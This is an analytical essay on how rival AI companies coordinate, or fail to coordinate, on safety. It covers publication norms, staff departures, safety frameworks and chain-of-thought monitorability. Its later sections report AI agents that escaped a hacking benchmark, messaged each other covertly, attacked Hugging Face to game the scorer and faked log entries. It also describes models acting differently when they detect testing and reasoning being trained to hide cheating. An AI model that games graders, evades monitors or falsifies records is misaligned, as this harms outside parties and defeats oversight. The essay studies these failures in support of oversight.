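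A company that finds a weakness in a rival's model should delay publication at most, giving the rival time to fix the flaw before its customers learn of it. DeepMind's reported fear of seeming hostile is understandable, since a competitor's criticism is self-interested and invites retaliation. But other researchers can check a published test, whatever the motive behind it. If companies avoid retaliation by never exposing one another's faults, they are cooperating at the public's expense, rather like the firms in the price-fixing models. They also lose a way to discover that a rival has broken a safety norm.

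The case for openness is strongest when a safety technique fails. If five companies, one after another, would each spend four months on the same failed technique, a report from the first would save the other four up to 16 months of work in total. Competitors would benefit from the report, but mostly by becoming better at safety.

Leaving failures unpublished can also make a useless technique look good. If 20 teams test it, one may well get a positive result by luck. If teams publish only successes, others will read about that result and not the other tests. Developers might then rely on the technique to keep a dangerous model under control. A short delay in publishing a failure is reasonable if the technique is still used to protect a product, because attackers would read the report too.

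DeepMind has been open about its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. Its interpretability team had put much of its effort into the tool. Shah and Farquhar report that the team found mainly negative results in practical use and moved most of its effort elsewhere. They believe that this and related changes of strategy significantly influenced researchers outside the company.

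### Whether safety research is exempt

There is little public evidence that companies formally exempt safety research from commercial review. In its charter, OpenAI promised to give safety research special importance, but it did not rule out managers delaying a safety paper. The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement covers threats and flaws that members choose to report to one another, which is different from letting researchers publish.

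DeepMind still publishes a good deal of safety work, whether or not its rules exempt that work. In April 2025, days after the embargo story, it released a 145-page safety paper that discussed existential risk and criticised parts of its rivals' approaches. The paper drew some criticism, with one expert telling Fortune (2025) that companies were far closer to building superhuman systems than to understanding how to control them.

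Shah and Farquhar, who work on DeepMind's main safety and alignment team, list dozens of publications from the following year or so. One reports that models may behave worse when they detect that they are being tested. The team discovered this while testing Gemini, which apparently treated the tests as measures of strategic skill rather than good behaviour. The result is unflattering to Gemini but doesn't compare it with a rival, and the Financial Times's sources said that managers were most sensitive about such comparisons.

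Shah and Farquhar write that most of the team's research on mitigations, the safeguards against severe misuse and other dangers, is unpublished. So is most of its recent experimental work on "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can assess their claims. Shah and Farquhar don't give reasons. One possible reason for not publishing the mitigations research is that some safeguards work better if attackers know little about them. The debate work may be unfinished, since they say they have not published it "yet".

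Outsiders cannot tell from published papers how many others managers delayed or refused. Each year, Google could report how many safety papers its researchers submitted for review, how long the reviews took and how many papers it blocked, without disclosing their contents. The Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of outside experts who would advise on difficult publication decisions under strict confidentiality agreements. These experts could read the blocked papers and judge whether Google blocked them to protect the public or to protect its products.

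## OpenAI and the organisations its former staff founded or joined

Researchers who lose confidence in an AI company sometimes start another one. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, and its former staff have founded Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, among others. They took ideas about safety with them but also became competitors.

### The splits

In 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others met for dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park, California. They worried that Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, would dominate AI. According to a news account kept by Longterm Wiki, the guests included Dario Amodei, an AI researcher. OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit. Amodei turned down a job there at first, then joined to lead its work on AI safety.

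OpenAI added a for-profit arm in 2019. In late 2020 Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, left with several colleagues to create Anthropic, which promised to put safety first. Safety was their stated reason for leaving, but a newspaper account carried by To Vima also describes quarrels over power and credit.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, six months after he helped the board remove Altman as chief executive. Altman had returned within days. In June, Sutskever and two partners announced Safe Superintelligence. They said it would build only a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, so that product deadlines could not interfere. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, left that September and announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She talked less about danger than Sutskever did. She wanted AI that people could understand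 and adapt to their own needs, and promised to publish research and code.

In January 2026 two of Mira Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, went back to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another early team member. Murati told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct", and OpenAI said it did not share her concerns. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise", and also point to the older companies' greater computing power and clearer product plans. Safe Superintelligence had already lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Nobody quoted in these reports mentions safety as a reason for going back, so a founder's safety concerns may not be enough to keep a new company's staff together.

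The first of these splits seems to have sped up the race. In late 2022 OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately ordered staff to hurry out a competing product, according to four people quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Anthropic had trained its own chatbot, Claude, earlier that year and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI's response looks like a real case of the race model, in which a leader takes less care when it learns that a rival is close behind. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blames the split between the two companies for a race-like dynamic. But Google and Meta also had chatbots by then, so the race might have started within a year or so anyway.

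### One researcher at three companies

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, developed a widely used method for training AI by trial and error and led the team that turned a language model into ChatGPT. In August 2024 he moved to Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and return to hands-on work. He also said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. At Anthropic he joined Jan Leike, whose alignment duties at OpenAI he had taken over that May. Schulman left about six months later to become chief scientist of Thinking Machines, where he worked again with Murati and Zoph. Zoph had helped him build OpenAI's post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable product.

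When Zoph returned to OpenAI, Schulman had former close colleagues in senior jobs at both of his previous employers. If he heard a rumour about a dropped safety test, he would know whom to ask, although confidentiality agreements would limit what they could tell him. Each new employer also gained his knowledge of how to train a chatbot.

The same expertise can serve both safety and competition. In 2017 six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's judgements of which of two behaviours was better. They meant it partly as safety research, because people often find it easier to recognise what they want than to write it as a formula. The method later became central to making ChatGPT useful enough to sell.

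The six have since dispersed. Amodei and Tom Brown co-founded Anthropic. Leike went from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic, while Shane Legg stayed at DeepMind. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the research centre from which METR grew. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), published by critics of the company, calls the timing of his appointment a public-relations move. Even so, the seat gives him formal authority at his former employer.

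### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter offers an unusually direct answer to the race problem. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

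In the race model, a runner-up that sincerely made this promise would have an enmity of zero. It would have no reason to cut corners on safety to overtake the leader, so the leader could take full safety precautions without losing its lead.

The promise is much easier to apply to one rival than to several, partly because "success" has two possible meanings. If it means building AGI first, only one project at a time can have a better-than-even chance. Five equally matched projects would each have at most a 20 per cent chance, so none would trigger the promise, even if it was certain that one of them would succeed within two years. If success means building AGI at all, several projects could qualify at once. If three rivals each had a 60 per cent chance, OpenAI would have to choose one to help, and the other two would still be racing.

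OpenAI would also have to decide which rivals share its values. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with it about safety, so each company might think the other should stop. Investors may object too, now that OpenAI is a for-profit company preparing to sell shares to the public.

Competition law is another obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, and its claims are unproven. Even so, a lawyer might reasonably hesitate over a contract in which one leading AI company agrees to stop competing with another.

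Even much smaller forms of help have proved difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. A later deal to do so reached the contract stage and then collapsed, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026).

OpenAI published new principles in April 2026. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found that they don't mention stepping aside for another project, which OpenAI had promised to do in its 2018 Charter. OpenAI instead expects that it may need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further. In *Our principles*, it promises to be open about "when, how, and why" its principles change. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so it is unclear whether the old promise still applies.

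### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are probably the best evidence that splits can spread a safety norm. In a framework, a company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon. It also says how it will test for them and what safeguards it must have before it continues training or releases the model. The company aims to settle these rules before it has a profitable product to approve.

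Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, with help from ARC Evals, which later became METR. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, and Paul Christiano, who founded its parent organisation, had both worked at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

| Developer | First framework | How it grades danger | Original limit | Later change |
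| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Safety levels loosely based on those for biological laboratories | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Dropped the promise to pause alone, February 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Low, medium, high or critical in four areas | Release nothing above medium, and develop nothing above high, after safeguards | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without them, April 2025 |
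| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | "Critical capability levels" in four areas | Put work on hold, or take other steps, if safeguards are not ready | Added harmful manipulation, September 2025 |

Four days after DeepMind published its framework, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish their own frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

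Shared staff help explain where the idea came from and why the early frameworks resemble one another. Government pressure better explains why so many other companies adopted them. In October 2023, before a summit at Bletchley Park, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies and recommended this kind of framework. That same week, OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which would write and run its framework. Several Seoul signatories, such as Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates, had no obvious link to OpenAI's former staff, and many companies published close to the government deadline.

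Former OpenAI staff do not reliably bring the norm of publishing safety frameworks to their new companies. Elon Musk's xAI hired several founding researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind, but had published only a draft framework by the February 2025 deadline. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines were not among the 12 companies that METR counted with frameworks in 2025, though they had less need of one because neither had released a frontier model. A better test of whether staff spread the norm would compare companies that face the same government pressure but employ different numbers of people from Anthropic or OpenAI.

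Adopting a framework is also easier than keeping it when rivals don't. Anthropic's leaders defended the 2026 change by saying that stopping alone, while less careful developers continued, might not make the world safer. The same reasoning applies in the two-company game. It also makes OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals seem fair, but the exception becomes more dangerous as companies multiply, because one company's lapse could excuse all the others. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing a high-risk model without safeguards, the chance that the exception applies is 10 per cent with one rival, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

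Anthropic and OpenAI have both acted on their thresholds. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of biological knowledge. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed its next model after deciding that the model's hacking ability had reached the critical threshold. In 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by publishing safety details for Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Google said it was meeting its commitments. No one could impose a penalty for breaking the Seoul promises, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

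### Safety teams that closed

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Leike, to find ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so the team tried a substitute in which GPT-2, a weak model, produced the training labels for GPT-4, a much stronger one. On language tasks, with some adjustments to the training, GPT-4 performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A strong model could therefore outperform the weak model that supervised it, but weak supervision still did not bring out its full ability.

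Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received the computing power OpenAI had promised.

Leike was working at Anthropic within two weeks. Fortune (2024) described Anthropic as the main beneficiary of researchers' unease about careless employers. Losing researchers in this way penalises a careless company, like the fine in the two-company game, but it also strengthens a rival.

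OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. The team had advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for AGI.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety.

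In both accounts, senior staff handle separate risks within existing teams, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a team. The new arrangement could work well, since people who assess a danger may learn more by working beside the engineers who build the model. It could also make dangers that span several subjects easier to miss, such as a model using its hacking skills to obtain biological data. Outside evaluators and safety staff at rival companies may find it harder to know whom to contact.

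Nobody appears to have lost a job, so OpenAI has kept most of the team's tacit knowledge. Safety staff also join OpenAI as well as leave it. Dylan Scandinaro, who ran the team, came from Anthropic in February and now works on the risks of AI that improves itself.

### What former employees may say

Former staff can warn others only if their contracts allow it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned and which was often worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

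Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. Two months later Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also restricted criticism, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

These terms could badly damage coordination even if nobody enforced them, because outsiders, including rivals, who heard no complaints from former staff could not tell whether the staff had none or were afraid to speak.

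In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter about companies' "substantial non-public information", under the title *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four things:

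- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body
- a culture that lets staff discuss risks publicly while protecting trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who go public after other channels fail

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee would decide when the other channels had failed. The most alarmed employee could then act for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. But if a company can veto every disclosure, the public may hear nothing until after an accident. An independent body that can read confidential evidence would reduce both problems.

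### Leaving or staying

Public resignations became more common in 2026, and some were over issues other than catastrophic risk. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February over its advertising plans and the possibility that ChatGPT could manipulate users, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By the autumn, the debate was mainly about whether people worried about human extinction should work at frontier AI companies.

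In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped create modern AI, addresses the researchers he trained and those who built on his work. He argues that safety work inside these companies does not slow the race enough and sometimes gives way to shipping the next model. He rejects the claim that a particular company or country must win the race because its rivals would be worse, since he thinks none of them is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to develop. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time. He admits that he once ignored warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and suspects that others are now doing the same.

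Bengio accepts that there are "real reasons to continue", especially the information and resources that insiders have. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he asks readers to help organisations like it. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. Bengio therefore has an interest in whether researchers take his advice, but LawZero also gives those who do a possible place to work.

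Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risk but were "locked in a race to get there first". Few outsiders could make that comparison, and Coxon could make it only because he had worked at both companies.

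The former Anthropic employee's evidence is limited because he had spent only four months at the company and told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen it compromise safety. He feared that competition would force it to. But he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, which makes it less likely that his departure was a publicity stunt. He also criticised OpenAI while still owning shares in it, which would have been much riskier under its old exit terms.

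Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Sanders said he would introduce it soon, so he may have been planning it before Coxon resigned.

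David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit around the start of October. He wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies should copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was now moving too fast to take the care it needed. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers. The same week, it cancelled the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests.

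Joe Benton and Josh Engels left AI companies for METR, where they kept some access to the companies' models. Benton, who had been on Anthropic's safety team, expects competition to make every frontier company spend too little on safety. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says he does not expect enough political support for restraint while outsiders cannot see what is happening at the frontier. He wants to show that independent checks are possible. He thinks companies also need legal protection, because they could face antitrust claims if they agreed to hold back together.

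Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (*谷歌研究员离职警告*, 2026). He plans to study why models behave in ways their developers did not intend and whether existing safeguards are good enough. At METR, he and Benton can use what they learned inside one company to examine several. For example, they may know which tests a company finds easy to pass or which records an investigator should request. They will still depend on the companies for access. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, but METR cannot compel Anthropic's rivals to do the same.

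There is also evidence that researchers can change a company by staying. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how a small group of researchers gained influence at OpenAI because the company could not easily replace them. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

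It is hard to know how much of this the researchers caused. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's positions followed from what it saw in its own technology. Curi's sources also say that executives were responding to public anger and safety incidents, and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. The employees believe they had a real effect, and a source close to the Trump administration agreed, complaining that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy.

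Staying and leaving are less opposed than the debate suggests. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety seriously to keep their best researchers. If so, employees who stay have influence partly because others have left, which makes their own threat to resign more credible.

The best choice may also depend on the researcher's job. A company loses some of its ability to build more powerful models when a pretraining researcher like Coxon leaves and does not join a rival, but if it loses a safety researcher, it may build them just as quickly and with less care. Bengio's advice therefore seems stronger for people who make models more capable than for people who test them, unless the testers can do the same work from outside. If only the most careful company loses its capability researchers, though, less careful rivals may catch up. Benton describes colleagues who fear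 this and think less conscientious people would replace them.

Staff who stay could lose influence if companies succeed in automating AI research, because employers would need fewer of the people who now have the power to object. Their influence is already limited. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

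## The joint paper on readable AI reasoning and the firing of its authors

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July 2025, when all three worked elsewhere, they had helped write a paper proposing an industry-wide safety norm that developers take care to preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning.

### Why it helps to read a model's reasoning

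Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text is called a chain of thought, and chain-of-thought monitorability is how well it lets people see what a model is doing and why. A developer can have a second AI read the text and flag problems, such as a plan to cheat. The developer can then block the action or have a person review it.

The text is informative partly because of how transformers work. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer cannot get back to an early one unless the model writes it down and reads it again. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the text as working memory. A model can solve a short problem in its layers alone, but it has to write out a long plan, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers. Many of the worst things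 a model could do, such as secretly copying itself out of a company's computers, probably require long plans.

Models also tend to write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Korbak and colleagues think this habit is less dependable, because a model might drop it once it detects that somebody is reading.

Ordinary training choices can destroy the benefit. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that gets good results. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. But if a company penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and both earn the same reward.

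Companies can also make their models' reasoning harder to read in less obvious ways. Rewarding brevity may remove steps a monitor needs, and very long training on results alone may make the text drift from normal English. Some researchers are developing designs that let a model do much of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. If such a design were cheaper or more capable, a company that adopted it would gain an advantage over rivals that kept their models readable. In the two-company game, this would raise *c*, the reward for cutting corners while the other company takes care.

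### What the paper asked for

The paper had 41 authors. Eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic and six, including Korbak and Wang, at the UK AI Security Institute. Balesni was at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The others came from universities, non-profits and companies such as Meta and Amazon. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI for competing companies, endorsed the paper.

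Korbak and colleagues made three requests to frontier developers:

- develop standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning
- publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models
- use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model

For example, a developer whose model became harder to read during training might go back to an earlier version. A developer that chose a design without readable reasoning could explain the decision in the system card. The authors did not ask for a ban on training that affects the reasoning, because they thought some of it might make models safer overall. They also left open whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company might feel pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable.

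No author could commit their employer to anything, and the paper states that the views are the authors' own. But some, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had a lot of influence over how companies trained models. An engineer who objected to a risky training method could now point out that senior people at their company and its main rivals had warned against it. Government and non-profit researchers had also signed, which made it harder to dismiss the warning as one company's attempt to slow down another.

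The paper therefore did much to establish a common view of the risk, the first requirement of coordination. Published test results would provide some of the second, information about what others are doing. But the paper offered no way to check those results and no penalty for ignoring its requests. It mainly recommended that developers "consider" how their decisions affect monitorability. A company could follow that advice and still release a less readable model.

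### What the companies did

Researchers soon proposed ways to measure the problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets out inexpensive scores for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the reasoning includes what a reader needs to reach the same answer). Any capable language model can assign the scores by following published instructions, so rival companies could run the same test. Google DeepMind's safety researchers developed another measure, opaque serial depth, for designs that let models reason without writing.

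Before the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents. After the incident, it made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. But monitoring is useful only while the reasoning stays informative. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter about the dismissals, that monitorability dropped in OpenAI's newer Astra models and that Korbak had worked on finding the cause. They also quote Pachocki's public statement that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

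Anthropic's clearest public step was to open its internal systems to METR's researchers in October for safety reviews, which Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. This access could help METR check whether the models' reasoning remains readable, although it wasn't granted specifically for that purpose.

The companies made these decisions separately. Balesni was still working on joint commitments to prevent further loss of monitorability when OpenAI fired him. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that help people oversee AI systems were weakening.

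A more hopeful follow-up, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), found that developers can train models to produce more informative reasoning, including models whose monitorability had already declined. It distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may leave out information the monitor needs, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. The first is the most serious because a better monitor cannot recover missing information.

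Nobody yet knows how well the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade monitoring. If it survives, companies could repair some of the damage they have done, which would make the norm easier to keep. The simple rule of leaving the reasoning alone would then not always be the best.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 the written reasoning of OpenAI's models became evidence in an investigation. OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model hacks into software to retrieve a hidden code. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which were separate copies of the models, each supposed to work alone. None of OpenAI's models had solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some of these tasks were probably impossible.

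Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on a server meant only for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. They already had a way to work out the hidden codes, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they got the codes.

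Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a strong argument for readable reasoning, but OpenAI was judging its own system with hindsight, and for its review it had improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

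Information was also not shared within OpenAI. In late May, one team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. Companies should not rely on friendships between former colleagues to pass warnings between rivals, since a warning can get lost even between two teams at the same company.

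OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions with the full reasoning attached and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could use the reasoning to study why agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. The records of actions were less trustworthy because agents had faked some entries in about 7 per cent of them, though only in small experiments.

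METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that nothing important was removed without disclosure. For commercial reasons, OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the reasoning. The investigators could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

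METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be tactful, even if the company doesn't pay it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and he had written the 2025 paper with Greenblatt and METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes. These relationships may have helped the investigation go more quickly. They also made the boundary between helping a trusted colleague and disclosing company information very important.

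### Two accounts of the dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A week later, they published their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. All three had arrived with contacts at other institutions. Korbak had worked at Anthropic and the UK institute. Wang had interned at OpenAI in 2019 and led a team at the UK institute before returning. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research.

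In the letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that Korbak tried to follow OpenAI's existing policies while the company was still developing its rules for an unprecedented investigation. They say close communication with METR was essential to building trust. They also write that Balesni discussed his work on joint commitments with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company.

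They deny giving The Information the material for an article about a supposedly less monitorable design at OpenAI. They say the article harmed their own efforts to agree with other companies on limits to such designs.

Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

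OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct with multiple violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, 2026). The company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

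Korbak disputes this. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both sides could be sincere, since a researcher may share something that company policy forbids while believing that sharing it is part of the job. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time. The written policies and the messages would help settle this, but they probably contain some of the information that OpenAI wants to protect.

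### The limits of informal trust

A researcher who knows and trusts an investigator can answer a question in minutes, whereas a legal department may need weeks to approve the answer. The researcher can also point out which records are misleading or what the investigator has forgotten to ask. Much of this knowledge would be hard to put into a formal report.

However, the employer may not have agreed to release the information, even to a trustworthy investigator. A company has good reasons to control some of this information, such as details of unrepaired security flaws and training methods that rivals could copy. If it can't rely on staff to protect this information, it may stop inviting outsiders altogether.

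Unclear rules can discourage even useful conversations that the company would have allowed. As an invented example, suppose that an employee thinks each conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 2 per cent chance of dismissal. Over 50 conversations a year, and treating each risk as independent, the chance of losing the job is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

Most people would not risk dismissal for a conversation, even one that is almost certainly safe. The three researchers fear that their own dismissal has deterred former colleagues from such conversations. Nobody has published evidence on how many conversations have stopped.

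### Clearer ways to share

Written contracts can settle in advance who may see what, what evaluators may publish and who decides disputes. OpenAI has had outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4 and lets them use their own methods. Accident investigations are harder to plan because nobody knows at first which records matter or which secrets they contain. The Decoder reported that, after the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that companies log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the most serious in depth. If companies did this routinely, they could name contacts and train them in the rules before the next emergency.

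The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement would probably not have covered either Korbak's or Balesni's work. METR is not a member, so the agreement did not apply to Korbak's conversations with it. Balesni was dealing with other companies, but the agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, and a design that makes reasoning unreadable is not clearly any of these. The Forum could add a category for changes in monitorability, which would let members warn each other about training choices that make reasoning harder to read. But a joint promise to avoid certain designs goes further than sharing information and might lead to the kind of competition lawsuit that AI companies already face over slowing down.

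Companies can also test one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their 2025 pilot. Anthropic used long simulated conversations to see how models behaved in difficult, high-stakes situations. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said that no single team could think of every useful test. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI's o3 model was better aligned than one of Anthropic's Claude models. Exchanges like this let one company find faults that another has missed, without either revealing how it trains its models.

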